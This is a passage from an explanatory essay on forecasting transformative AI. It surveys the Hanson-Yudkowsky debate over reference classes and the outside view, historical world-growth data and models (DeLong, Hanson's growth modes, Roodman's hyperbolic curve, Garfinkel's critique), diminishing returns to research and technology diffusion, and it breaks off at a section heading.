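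Hanson's rule was to test a new theory where evidence is plentiful before relying on it where evidence is scarce, because new theories are easy to invent. An astronomer who explains the voids in the distant universe with a new kind of matter should ask where that matter might turn up closer to Earth. Anyone with a theory of Einstein's insights should see whether it also explains ordinary insights, because there are too few people like Einstein to study. People should likewise test a theory of self-improving machines on familiar kinds of growth before trusting it.

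Hanson raised a related objection to an argument that Yudkowsky had built from equations. Yudkowsky reasoned that when a system's output goes back into improving the system, growth should nearly always either fizzle out or explode, because only a finely balanced rate of diminishing returns would keep it at a pace humans could follow. Hanson imagined a start-up using the same reasoning to attract investors. It has examined many models of demand, and in almost all of them investors either lose most of their million dollars or make billions, so it argues that even a 0.1% chance of making billions makes the venture a great investment. The pitch fails because very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions.

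This is a good objection even if AI does not resemble farming. The share of possible equations that lead to an explosion is a poor guide to how often explosions happen.

### Yudkowsky's case for following the causes

Yudkowsky agreed that the outside view beats detailed planning on some problems. He recommended it for problems that resemble many earlier ones in their causes, especially where planners tend to be too optimistic. If every part of a system behaves predictably, he wrote, people can calculate a result that nobody has seen before, as engineers did when they plotted the course of the first moon rocket. But if the underlying causes have changed, there is no agreed set of similar cases and no way to calculate an exact answer. A forecaster can then use only what he called the weak inside view, which means thinking through the new causes and drawing loose conclusions, without numbers,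 on points where the evidence is lopsided.

His main example was Moore's law, the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. In 2008 he did not object to extending the trend to 2015. But human engineers produce that trend, and their neurons have run at the same speed throughout. If minds that think a million times faster took over the engineering, he expected progress to speed up, and said he would be "downright indignant" if it did not. He distrusted any forecast that extended a pattern past a change in its cause.

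Suppose computing power doubles every 18 months, the researchers themselves run on the newest chips, and each doubling takes the same amount of thought. The first doubling takes 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, so in principle infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. If each doubling instead takes twice as much thought as the one before, the researchers' extra speed only offsets the extra work, and every doubling still takes 18 months. In 1996 Yudkowsky asked what would happen once computers were doing the research. By 2008 he thought this framing was naive, and he refused to give any such timetable.

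Past data cannot easily show which version is closer to the truth. Yudkowsky pointed out that the record of Moore's law fits at least three accounts. Chips might have improved simply as time passed, or because investment grew even faster than computing power and ran into diminishing returns, or because researchers thinking at a certain speed kept working on them. All three give the same curve as long as human brains do the research.

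Some of these possibilities are less plausible than others. If each doubling had needed twice as much thought as the last, keeping up the pace for fifty years would have taken about ten billion times as much thought by the end. Better design software supplied some extra thought, but hardly that much. This favors Yudkowsky's prediction of a speedup, but chipmakers also have to build factories and run experiments, which faster thinking shortens much less. His argument is better evidence that progress would speed up than of how much, and it is no evidence that a single project would capture the gains.

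Yudkowsky also asked Hanson which tested theories could predict what would have happened if researchers had run on computers from 1970 onward. Hanson pointed to a growth model he had adapted from a standard one in which productivity rises with practice. Yudkowsky objected that it made machine workers cheaper over time but left out minds faster than human ones. He asked how many new assumptions one could add to a standard model before it no longer counted as tested. Hanson explained that economists often combine the number of workers, their hours and their speed into a single quantity of labor. Yudkowsky replied that a hundred times as many people do not achieve what the original group would in a hundred times as many years, just as nine women cannot have a baby in one month. Hanson accepted that a model could reasonably treat researchers' speed separately.

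By then both men were extending theory beyond the cases that had tested it. Hanson had more to fall back on if he was wrong, because his starting point had a long record of use. But his rule gave forecasters no way to tell how far they could depart from a tested model before the tests stopped supporting their forecasts.

### The first replicator

Yudkowsky's example of a break with no precedent was the origin of life. In his account, for about nine billion years after the Big Bang, nothing in the universe improved by building on earlier successes. Stars formed and burned out, and one that lasted longer or shone brighter passed nothing on to the next. Then a molecule, or perhaps a ring of chemicals that each helped the next to form, began copying itself.

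When a molecule began copying itself, the mistakes in the copies mattered more than their number. In Yudkowsky's illustration, the probability of such a molecule forming by chance is 1 in 10³⁰, and ten billion copies would raise the odds of finding one to only 1 in 10²⁰. But some of the faulty copies were better at copying themselves, and their descendants varied in turn. Repeated often enough, this process became a search for better designs, and it produced every living thing.

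An observer who had watched the universe until just before life began, and who reasoned only from past cases, would have found the idea of a squirrel absurd. Yet the atoms were behaving as they always had, so someone who could follow the chemistry in enough detail might have predicted life. Yudkowsky thought the origin of life was the only event comparable in scale to an AI redesigning itself, but he did not suggest extrapolating from it.

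Hanson disputed almost none of this history, though he thought life had probably begun before the Earth existed. The example shows that a sharp break can happen without a precedent, but it provides much less evidence about whether any particular break is coming. Someone who had repeatedly predicted that no replicator would appear would have been right for billions of years before being wrong once. Yudkowsky also admitted that if he had seen the first replicator, he might have expected it to spread no further than its tidal pool, so reasoning about causes could have failed here too.

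Yudkowsky later asked Hanson how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only theories tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some imaginable observers would not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast. Yudkowsky found it hard to think of a historical case in which extrapolating a trend and reasoning about its causes had given opposite answers. Such a case would have shown which method to trust.

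### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he wrote that if he had to choose a class, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude that anyone who expected things to continue much as before would look "pathetically overconservative". But he saw no point in arguing this way, because people could always pick whichever class fit afterward. They would compare AI to the origin of life if one AI took off by itself, to the invention of farming if the whole economy accelerated, and to the apocalypse predicted in the Book of Daniel if nothing happened.

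Yudkowsky accepted reference classes for some forecasts. Students who plan to finish an essay ten days early typically finish one day early, and a forecaster can learn this from many past assignments that are as similar to the next one as they are to one another. Yudkowsky compared them to balls drawn from the same barrel. Hanson's growth series had only four entries, running from the first animal brains to modern industry over more than 500 million years. The outside view worked in experiments on homework and Christmas shopping, but Yudkowsky objected to using those results to justify applying it to a series like Hanson's.

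Hanson replied in the comments that he had argued about these questions at length and had never tried to end the discussion. He saw the inside and outside views as two ends of a scale. People nearer the outside end reason in short steps from features that everyone knows to be useful, while those nearer the inside end use longer chains of inference and concepts that describe a thing's internal workings. For any concept, including "intelligence" and "self-improving", he wanted to know what it left out and how useful it had been to people who had used it before.

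In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson (2013) denied that he believed in one true analogy and called the history of growth a "useful if weak data-driven prior". He wrote that dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over the last few million years, but there had been only three large, sudden and lasting increases in the overall growth rate. He argued that the ability of AIs to redesign their own minds would be one more factor, and so probably not enough by itself to cause a fourth increase.

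If "dozens" means 60, the base rate is 5%. That is a better figure than three out of three, because the class now includes factors that did not transform growth. But it depends on what counts as a separate factor, and Hanson provided no list. He also allowed an exception for any factor that is unusually powerful according to growth theory. Machines able to replace human workers are an obvious candidate, since they raised annual growth at least tenfold in Hanson's own model. Growth economics therefore gives some support to a global speedup, but not to the idea that one small project would keep the benefits to itself, which Hanson found the least likely part of Yudkowsky's scenario.

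*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a later critique from someone on Yudkowsky's side, asks how anyone knows when to apply a trend. It gives the example of predicting whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would wipe out humanity. Nobody would object that economic transitions have always taken longer than a few minutes, because people know what bombs do. The forecaster has therefore analyzed the causes before choosing a class of past events. Hanson answered that the critic had offered no other basis for estimating how often such things happen and was appealing only to uncertainty.

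Both have a point. Choosing a class does take some causal reasoning, as Yudkowsky said in 2008. Once the class is chosen, though, its cases provide an estimate of the probability, and causal reasoning about AI has rarely produced one that both sides accept. A critic who rejects the base rate still needs some way to tell a 10% risk from a 1% risk.

Hanson has continued to make the same complaint about discussions of AI risk. In *Vet Abstractions*, he suggests applying a new concept to known examples and, where two concepts overlap, checking whether they lead to the same conclusions. He trusts academic fields more than informal communities because academics challenge one another's concepts. One reader replied that respected physicians before the twentieth century had been wrong about most things, and that medicine improved when they began checking ideas against experiments. This is a fair limit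 on Hanson's argument, because the long use of a concept is evidence for it only if its users would have noticed when it failed.

### How far the term has stretched

Part of the confusion comes from the term "outside view". In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo listed the things he had heard people call an "outside view" and the things he had heard them call an "inside view". One well-known model of when advanced AI might arrive appeared on both lists. Extending a trend counted as an outside view, but it counted as an inside view if someone gave a reason for choosing that trend.

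Kokotajlo also worried about people who notice a bias in their community and shift their estimate to correct for it. They choose the size of the correction by intuition instead of basing it on past cases, and they usually ignore biases that push the other way. He advised people to stop using both terms and name the actual method.

Kokotajlo opened the essay with someone's remark that, because nobody has ever seen AGI take off, people can study it only with outside-view considerations. He thought this was backward, because a long record of past takeoffs is what would make a reference class useful.

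### Assumptions about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disagreements about AI stem more from people's views of history than from their technical knowledge. They divide participants in the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, and weak ones consider it likely. Weak skeptics make long-range forecasts but expect slower progress, while strong skeptics think such forecasts are not worth making. The camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far back and ahead a forecaster should look, and whether technological progress will accelerate, hold steady or stall.

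The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis drew on much of the same data but disagreed about what it shows. Individual technologies tend to follow an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. Kurzweil sees history as a chain of such curves, each steeper than the last, that together form endless exponential growth. Modis thinks the whole chain is the middle of one larger S-curve. The two shapes look nearly the same until growth starts to slow, so a good fit to past data can't show which of them is right. Modis's method has also produced a poor forecast. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet.

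Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists have a heavy burden of argument, because they must show that machine intelligence is feasible, that the historical process stays much the same over the long run, and that progress will continue exponentially. This fairly describes what Kurzweil must show, but it does not fit Yudkowsky, who expected a break because he thought the process would change. Hanson is also hard to place, since he used history both to predict an enormous speedup and to argue against a local takeover. The three questions are also more open to evidence than the paper suggests. It cites an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which bears directly on whether progress will speed up or stall.

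### Checking whether a case is relevant

Forecasters can start with Yudkowsky's suggestion to list the past events as plain facts, without labels such as "singularity" or "transition", and see how much those facts still imply about the future event. They can then ask what caused the outcome in each case and whether the same cause is present now.

Hanson and Yudkowsky are closer on local takeover than their choice of precedents suggests. Hanson observed that the first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, whereas the gains from farming and industry were spread much more evenly. He attributed the difference mainly to information becoming easier to copy. Yudkowsky accepted that leaks of information would narrow a leader's advantage, but argued that improvements would be hard to share between AIs with different designs. He noted that AI programs in 2008 hardly ever exchanged what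 they had learned. So whether farming or the first form of life is the better precedent depends largely on how quickly rivals can copy a leading AI's advances, which researchers on either side can observe.

Relevance also depends on what the forecaster wants to know, because an event can be unprecedented in one respect and ordinary in another. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (2025) argues that ordinary base rates may stop being valid for phenomena that fit no class. There are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a base rate, but a data center built to train one is still a construction project, so Flyvbjerg's method for estimating overruns can still apply to it.

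Forecasters should also set the rule for which events count before they look at the outcomes. Nobody can apply the rule "changes that sped up the world economy" without already knowing the outcomes. A better rule is "inventions that took over a large share of human work", which would include inventions that barely affected growth. One person could write the rule and another could collect every case that meets it before anyone looks up what happened. This precaution works poorly for farming and industry, since everyone already knows how they turned out. It is more useful with a large number of obscure cases.

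A conclusion deserves more trust if it holds across different reference classes. A commenter in *contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, an online discussion, recommended using only the cases that belong to every proposed class. For advanced AI, this soon leaves no cases. Farming and industry, for example, both fit the classes "new technologies" and "growth transitions", but neither fits "new kinds of mind".

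Comparing results across the classes works better. All four suggest that enormous changes are rare, with only a handful of growth transitions in millions of years, one species with human intelligence, and no explosions among the six technologies or the prophecies. The classes differ in who benefits when such a change does come. Farming and industry enriched many competing groups, while the first replicator and the human species left their rivals far behind. We can therefore be fairly confident that enormous changes are rare, but less confident that their gains will be widely shared.

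A forecaster who cannot choose between classes can give each one a weight. Suppose the technologies and growth transitions together imply a 1% chance of a local takeover, and the new minds imply 50%. With 90% of the weight on the first group and 10% on the second, the combined estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 6%. Reducing the weight on new minds to 1% lowers the estimate to about 1.5%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the weight given to a class with one clear member, which the forecaster cannot get from a base rate.

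## The growth of the world economy as a precedent for faster growth

There is more numerical data on growth transitions than on any of the other classes proposed for advanced AI. Economists have estimated world output back to the Stone Age, and forecasters have used much the same record to support three very different predictions. Hanson concluded that the economy could start doubling every few weeks. The economist David Roodman fitted a curve on which growth accelerates until output becomes infinite, probably around 2047. Most economists expect growth of a few percent a year at most.

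Much of the record comes from Bradford DeLong, an economic historian at the University of California, Berkeley. He made one set of estimates with an allowance for the value of entirely new kinds of goods and another without it. The second set gives these approximate doublings since the year 0:

| Doubling ended | Years it took | Equivalent annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 1570 | 600 | 0.1% |
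| 1765 | 200 | 0.3% |
| 1860 | 100 | 0.7% |
| 1900 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1940 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1960 | 20 | 3.5% |
| 1975 | 15 | 4.7% |
| 1995 | 20 | 3.5% |

The next doubling of the world economy also took roughly 20 years. Until about 1960, almost every doubling took less time than the one before it, but then the acceleration stalled.

Scott Alexander's *1960*, an essay on that stall, imagines an Egyptian or Roman economist with modern methods extending the trend and finding that it reached infinity around the early 21st century. But the projected date depends on the period used. *Historical economic growth trends*, a review of the same kind of data by the research group AI Impacts, finds that growth between the years 0 and 500 points to a date between 1700 and 2000, while growth over the next five centuries points to about 2100. A Roman also could not have made the projection, because modern scholars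 reconstructed the figures long afterward.

### Hanson's growth modes

A growth mode is a long period in which output doubles at a roughly steady rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson tried to describe all of human history with a few of them. In his account, a new mode begins as a small part of the old economy and grows at its own faster rate until it dominates. Suppose a new sector starts at a thousandth of the size of the old one and doubles every 15 years, while the old one doubles every 900. The new sector needs about 150 years to catch up, and total growth barely changes for the first century.

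Hanson used DeLong's series. Because most people before modern times lived near subsistence, DeLong inferred income per person from the rate of population growth and multiplied it by population. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted two newer population estimates, of about 10,000 people around 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. That gave him 54 data points, but only those two cover nearly all of the hunting era.

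He first added together four exponential curves, which fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%. The best hyperbolic curve had an error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. But one of the four exponentials, with a doubling time of 58 years, did not correspond to any recognizable kind of economy. It seemed to be there only to smooth the change from farming to industry. Hanson therefore preferred a version with three exponentials and a more flexible way of combining each pair:

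C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes. When a is 1, the formula adds them. A larger a makes the switch more abrupt, and a value close to 0 makes it very gradual. The fitted value was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, two modes that competed for the same land and labor, and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, two modes that helped each other. This version had an average error of 1.7% with the same number of adjustable parameters.

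| Mode | Doubling time | Dominant from | Speedup over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

For the growth mode before hunting, when there was no economy, Hanson used the size of the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years.

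To forecast the next mode, he assumed that its speedup would resemble one of these three. Dividing 6.3 years by each speedup gives doubling times of 2.3, 2.1 and 1.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow more than six-million-fold in a year. The abstract of a later version of the paper describes the speed more dramatically, as a doubling time "measured in days, not years", but says the evidence only "weakly suggests" it.

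The close agreement among the three figures depends on how Hanson combined the curves. A simple sum of four exponentials fits the data almost as well and implies a next doubling time of about 18 days, five weeks, one year or four years, depending on which past speedup repeats. An economy that doubles every four years would still be growing extraordinarily fast, but governments and companies would have far more time to react.

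Hanson's dates for the next transition were even less precise. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings of output as the hunting or farming mode, the transition should have come in 1976 or 1996, before he published the revision. Using brain growth instead gave 2072, and a different way of counting doublings gave 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson also refitted his models to data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the 20th century, close to the actual 37-fold. The model he preferred predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method was better at estimating growth rates than dates.

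The years since then provide another test. Under the formula, total growth at the midpoint of a transition is the average of the two modes' rates, which for 2020 is about 5.5% a year. But world output doubled in the 19 years to 2019, which is growth of less than 4% a year. The full industrial mode should eventually grow at about 12% a year, and the record shows no sign of the world economy approaching that rate.

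In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson started from the observed doubling time of 15 years instead of the fitted 6.3. Past transitions had multiplied the growth rate by 60 to 250, so he projected that after the next one the economy would double in between a week and a month. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, he wrote, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

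Such a sudden change would have few precedents. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looked for times when output doubled without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, but the data for these periods are the weakest in the record. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify, because doubling times had shortened step by step before it.

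Hanson was less sure of the pattern than readers of his numbers might assume. The *Spectrum* article opens by saying he expects a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but Hanson complained on his blog that this was too bold and that his last draft had said only that one "may" follow. Later that year, in *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky asked him how surprised he would be if the sequence of exponentials did not continue. Hanson put the probability that it would not at between a quarter and a half. That much doubt is sensible for a series with two economic transitions, even if one rejects Yudkowsky's objection, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, that such different events do not form a class.

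### Roodman's accelerating curve

The farming and industrial revolutions need not be separate modes. They could be bumps on a single accelerating curve, and Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, treats both readings as live possibilities in *A note on historical economic growth*. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, developed the single curve in the most detail. Leaving out random shocks, his model says that

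g = s·yᴮ

where y is world output, g is its growth rate, s is a positive constant and B measures how strongly growth rises with the size of the economy. If B is 0, growth is exponential. Using output since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output then multiplies the growth rate by 2⁰·⁵⁵, or 1.46, so growth of 2% a year becomes 2.9%. AI Impacts arrived at a similar relationship, equivalent to a B between 0.5 and 0.75.

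An economy of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date because each doubling takes only 1/1.46, or about 68%, as long as the one before. If the next doubling takes 20 years, the following ones take 13.7, 9.3 and 6.4 years, and the time needed for all of them is

20 × (1 + 0.683 + 0.683² + …) = 20/(1 − 0.683) ≈ 63 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into those 63 years because each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion. The same is true for any B above 0, though lowering B to 0.1 postpones the date to about 300 years from now. In general, an economy growing at rate g₀ today reaches infinity after 1/(B·g₀) years.

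Roodman hoped that adding chance to the model would make the explosion possible rather than inevitable. He added random shocks, such as plagues or lucky inventions, that pushed growth up or down at every moment and had effects that carried forward. In one of the first twenty simulated histories the economy took off by 3000 BC, while in others it had not done so by AD 5000. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories. But starting from output in 2019, the chance in the fitted model that growth would never explode was only about 1 in 10⁶⁹. The median date for the explosion was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

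The figure of 1 in 10⁶⁹ assumes that the equation is correct, and Roodman did not believe that output would become infinite. In his plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, he read the infinity as a sign that something the model leaves out will eventually matter. For example, new ideas take time to spread, which alone would keep output finite. When he added natural resources that economic activity depletes to the model, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He took the projections as evidence that long-run growth is unstable and could go very high or very low.

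His case for acceleration also rests on standard growth theory. In a simple example, an economy has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If people double the first three, output doubles, as it would if they added a second copy of the economy. If they also double technology, they get twice as much from the same inputs, and output rises to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation can add four units to each input instead of one, taking each from 2 to 6. Output is then 6 × 6, or 36, so it grows ninefold in the second generation after quadrupling in the first.

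The curve fits less well where the data are best. Roodman refitted it using only the years before each data point, then compared that point with the model's predictions. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of those predictions, so the Industrial Revolution was a bigger break than his model predicted. The four points since 1990 were all low relative to the predictions, and the world has fallen well behind the curve. Without the model's random shocks, output would have had to grow by roughly 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year, in 2019 to reach infinity in 2047. Actual growth was little more than half that.

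### The case for steady growth

The third forecast relies on the most recent and reliable part of the record. Output per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year since 1870, through the arrival of electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers. Economists use the United States to represent the frontier, the countries that already have the best technology and can't grow by copying others. Hanson himself noted in IEEE Spectrum that no single technology had much effect on world growth between 1950 and 2003.

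Population growth is also slowing. Even in the United Nations' high projection, it falls from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. Growth in poorer countries should slow as well as they catch up, and Roodman calculated that a reasonable forecaster who looked only at these trends would expect world growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less. Experts in a survey reviewed by Open Philanthropy forecast, on average, that output per person would grow 2.1% a year until 2100, and all of them thought it at least 90% likely that this growth would average less than 5% a year. But they were shown growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and were not asked about advanced AI.

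How strongly the stall counts against acceleration depends on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of output. The stall's sixty years are only 0.5% of the 12,000 years in Roodman's data, but they contain about three of the fifteen doublings. Doublings are the better unit for testing his equation because it makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy, not the date. Between 1975 and 2015, output doubled about twice. With B at 0.55, the growth rate should have more than doubled, cutting the doubling time from 15 years to about 7. Instead, the doubling time rose to about 20 years. This is strong evidence that Roodman's equation stopped describing the world economy some decades ago, but not that growth will never accelerate again.

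A forecast of steady growth needs an explanation of why growth has been steady. Open Philanthropy gave a probability of about 75% to the explanation it found most plausible, which is that ideas get harder to find but the number of researchers keeps growing, and the two effects roughly cancel out. They can't keep doing so if population growth stops, so this theory predicts a slowdown unless something new happens. Roodman was not convinced that population explains why growth has been steady. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at much the same rate.

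He also pointed out that standard models produce steady growth because economists build it in, usually by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate. If technology depends on investment, as everything else in the model does, growth is almost never steady. In his own equation, it is steady only if B is exactly 0. Open Philanthropy therefore gave the steady trend more weight for the next few decades and acceleration more weight for the long run. This compromise is reasonable if nobody knows what keeps growth steady, but less so if the demographic account is right, because then the cause of the old acceleration has gone and the important question is whether anything will replace it.

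### Whether the ancient data can bear the weight

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, tested what he called the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, that the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the 20th century. Growth is clearly far faster now than it was in 5000 BC, but Garfinkel doubted that it rose smoothly in between, rather than staying low for millennia and then jumping.

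Most early population figures are educated guesses. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%, so a figure for the whole world in 3000 BC can hardly be precise. When Garfinkel fitted an equation like Roodman's to population before 1700, the exponent could plausibly have been anywhere from −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes 0, at which growth is exponential and there is no singularity. Radiocarbon evidence also suggested that each region's population grew in bursts, at about the time the region took up intensive farming. But Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that this evidence was useless for settling the question.

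Garfinkel thought that farming and industrial economies differed in too many ways for one equation to cover both. Before industry, nearly all energy came from plants and animals, most people were poor and uneducated, and hardly anyone did organized research. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also contributed a good deal to the surge in population after 1500, and Europe and Asia could gain these crops only once.

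Roodman replied in the comments that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether B equals 1, even though any B above 0 leads to a singularity. He also objected that Garfinkel had not specified a model of random error, which is needed to judge how badly a curve fits. But he accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and considered it quite possible that all the episodes are in the past. He added that separate episodes don't make an explosion less likely, since Hanson's modes also lead to an explosion if each new mode arrives sooner than the last.

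The argument is hard to settle because an error of a factor of two in a single ancient figure can remove most of the evidence for gradual acceleration. Suppose world output grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, whereas population, the best guide to output in that period, grew only about 50-fold. Growth must then have accelerated well before industrialization. But if output only doubled between the years 0 and 1500, the same rate gives 100-fold growth over the earlier 10,000 years, which is not far from the 50-fold estimate.

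Garfinkel's criticism therefore weakens the case for the 2047 date more than it weakens the general idea that growth can speed up. It also weakens Hanson's forecast, which depends on the same early figures. Both sides accept that growth rose enormously around the Industrial Revolution, so it is unwise to assume that growth can never exceed today's rate.

### What catch-up growth shows

Some countries have already grown much faster than the richest economies do. Japan in the 1950s and 1960s, and China for three decades from about 1980, grew at close to 10% a year, which doubles an economy in just over seven years. These precedents are evidence against the claim that societies can't absorb growth above 3%, because they show that people can build factories, retrain and move to cities several times faster than is usual in rich countries.

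These countries could grow so fast because others had already invented most of what they needed. Japan's growth slowed once it had caught up, and Roodman treats such spurts as temporary for this reason. Countries at the technological frontier have nobody to copy, but AI could produce inventions faster than companies put them to use, which would give even the richest countries a backlog like Japan's in 1955. Catch-up growth is fair evidence that world growth could then reach 10%. It is much weaker evidence for 30%, the rate Open Philanthropy calls explosive, because no large country has sustained anything close to it. At 30%, the economy doubles in about two years and eight months.

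### Diminishing returns to research

The main theoretical objection to an explosion is that research gets harder as it advances, because people find the easy ideas first. Keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If this holds for machines as well, an AI that makes itself better at research will also be left with harder research, and its progress could fade out instead of accelerating.

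Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly research gets harder. Let β be the percentage by which research effort must increase to keep progress at the same rate after technology improves by 1%. When an AI improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips, each 1% improvement supplies about 1% more research effort and raises the effort required by β percent. Progress therefore accelerates if β is below 1 and slows if it is above 1.

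The record of computer chips is less discouraging than the 18-fold increase in research effort suggests, because the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a million-fold over the same period. That makes β about 0.2, while economists' estimates for the economy as a whole are closer to 3. Supporters and critics of an explosion can therefore both cite real measurements, though neither comes from AI research.

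The condition is easier to meet if the economy can also make more machines. Suppose machines do all the work in laboratories and factories, and people invest the output in more of them. If the number of machines rises by 1%, technology can eventually rise by about 1/β percent, and output per machine rises with it. But some inputs, such as land, are fixed. If these account for a share γ of output, crowding lowers output per machine by about γ percent. Growth accelerates if

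1/β > γ

With β at 3 and γ at 0.1, the left side is 0.33 and growth accelerates, but with γ at 0.4, growth slows. Roodman makes the same general point, that total output can accelerate even while the returns to research fall. Diminishing returns are a strong argument against an explosion as long as people do the research, because richer societies no longer have more children, but the argument is much weaker if output can buy more researchers.

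### Why earlier machines did not speed up growth

Machines have been replacing human work for two centuries without any such explosion. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) concluded that for a single technology to speed up the whole economy, it would have to raise the return on the worst investment still thought worth making, which means improving almost every kind of capital at once. Hanson found that no technology so far had met this condition. Even free electricity would have changed little at first, because most of what customers paid for was delivery. The effect of cheap computers was likewise limited by a shortage of people who understood both computers and the businesses that used them.

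The same limit applies to automation in general. Suppose that making anything requires ten equal tasks, all done by people, and that engineers find a way to automate nine of them at no cost. Everyone can now move to the tenth task, so output rises tenfold. Output then stops rising, because the tenth task still needs people and there are no more of them. Spread over a century, a tenfold rise is about 2.3% a year, which is close to ordinary growth. By this reasoning, we should expect no explosion in growth while some tasks still need people, so two hundred years of automation without one provide little evidence about what would happen if machines could do the tenth task too.

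Full automation would remove the limit because people can manufacture machines much faster than they can raise and educate children. In standard growth models, doubling capital less than doubles output, since each worker can use only so much equipment. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines would double output, apart from the effect of fixed inputs. Growth would then depend on how quickly factories can make more machines, and any improvement in technology would raise it further. Open Philanthropy described this as restoring the feedback loop that ended in the 19th century, with more output leading to more AI systems instead of more people.

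Hanson had reached a similar view by 2008. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, while manufacturing was less than a tenth of the American economy. Even a miraculous factory, he argued, would therefore do less for growth than a machine that could replace workers in general. He compared the tasks that machines do best to land covered by a rising ocean. For a long time the water covers land gradually and makes the remaining land more valuable. But if many human jobs lie on a plateau at about the same height, a small further rise floods nearly all of them.

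This is a good reason to think that steam engines and computers are weak precedents for full automation. It does not show that full automation is near, or that automation will ever be complete. A few jobs that the law reserves for people, or that customers want people to do, could act as the tenth task. Robots also need metals, energy and building sites, and regulators can delay all three. Since the argument depends on nearly everything being automated, even a small exception could greatly reduce growth.

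### How to tell whether AI is speeding up AI research

Research on AI is one of the first places where the new loop could begin to close. The share of research tasks that AI can complete is a poor measure of how far this has gone. Even if AI did half the work instantly, people would still have to do the other half, so research would go at most twice as fast. The gain would be smaller if the tasks that AI fails also delay the rest of the work.

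A steady trend in what AI systems can do could also conceal a real contribution from AI. If each step is harder than the last, progress would have slowed without extra help, and AI may have supplied part of that help. Similarly, when software took over much of the work of chip design, Moore's law simply continued. To show whether AI is doing more than keeping the old trend going, a company would have to report how much computing power and human effort went into each gain, and whether that amount has begun to fall.

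## How long new technologies have taken to change economies

Even if AI began to speed up AI research, most of the economy could look the same for years, because an invention raises output only when people use it. Diffusion, the spread of an invention into use, includes the slow work of changing jobs, buildings and laws to suit it.

Economists have studied diffusion most closely in general purpose technologies, which have many uses, keep improving and make other inventions more valuable. The steam technologies behind the American industrial revolution took nearly 50 years to show up in productivity statistics, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*. Computers took about half as long. The first microprocessors went on sale in 1971. Chicago Booth reports that growth in American output per hour of work, previously 2.7% a year, fell to 1.5% between 1974 and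 1994, while businesses were buying computers, and recovered to about 3% only in the mid-1990s.

To apply such delays to AI, forecasters must choose when to start counting. A 25-year delay would have ended in 1981 if it began with the Dartmouth conference of 1956, but would end in 2037 if it began with the deep learning breakthroughs of 2012, or in 2047 if it began with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The causes of a delay are therefore more useful to a forecaster than its length, and historians understand them best for the electrification of American factories.

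### The electric factory

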